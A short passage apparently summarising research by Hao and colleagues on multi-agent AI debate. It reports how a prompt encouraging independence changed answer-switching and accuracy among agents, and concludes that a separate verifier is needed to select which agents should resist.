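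They then gave a prompt encouraging independence to the 20% of agents that seemed most likely to switch. In this group, harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points, helpful switches by 2.1, and switches from one wrong answer to another by 5.5. Accuracy changed by −0.8 points (95% interval −3.5 to +2.0), so the prompt had no detectable benefit.

The same kind of prompt worked much better when the researchers used the answer key to select only agents that had the right answer and had kept it under self-revision. Among the fifth of these agents most at risk of switching to a wrong answer, the prompt raised accuracy by 14.6 points. Because these agents were already right, the prompt could not suppress any helpful corrections. Hao and colleagues conclude that a practical version needs a way to check answers, such as a separate verifier, before selecting which agents should resist.
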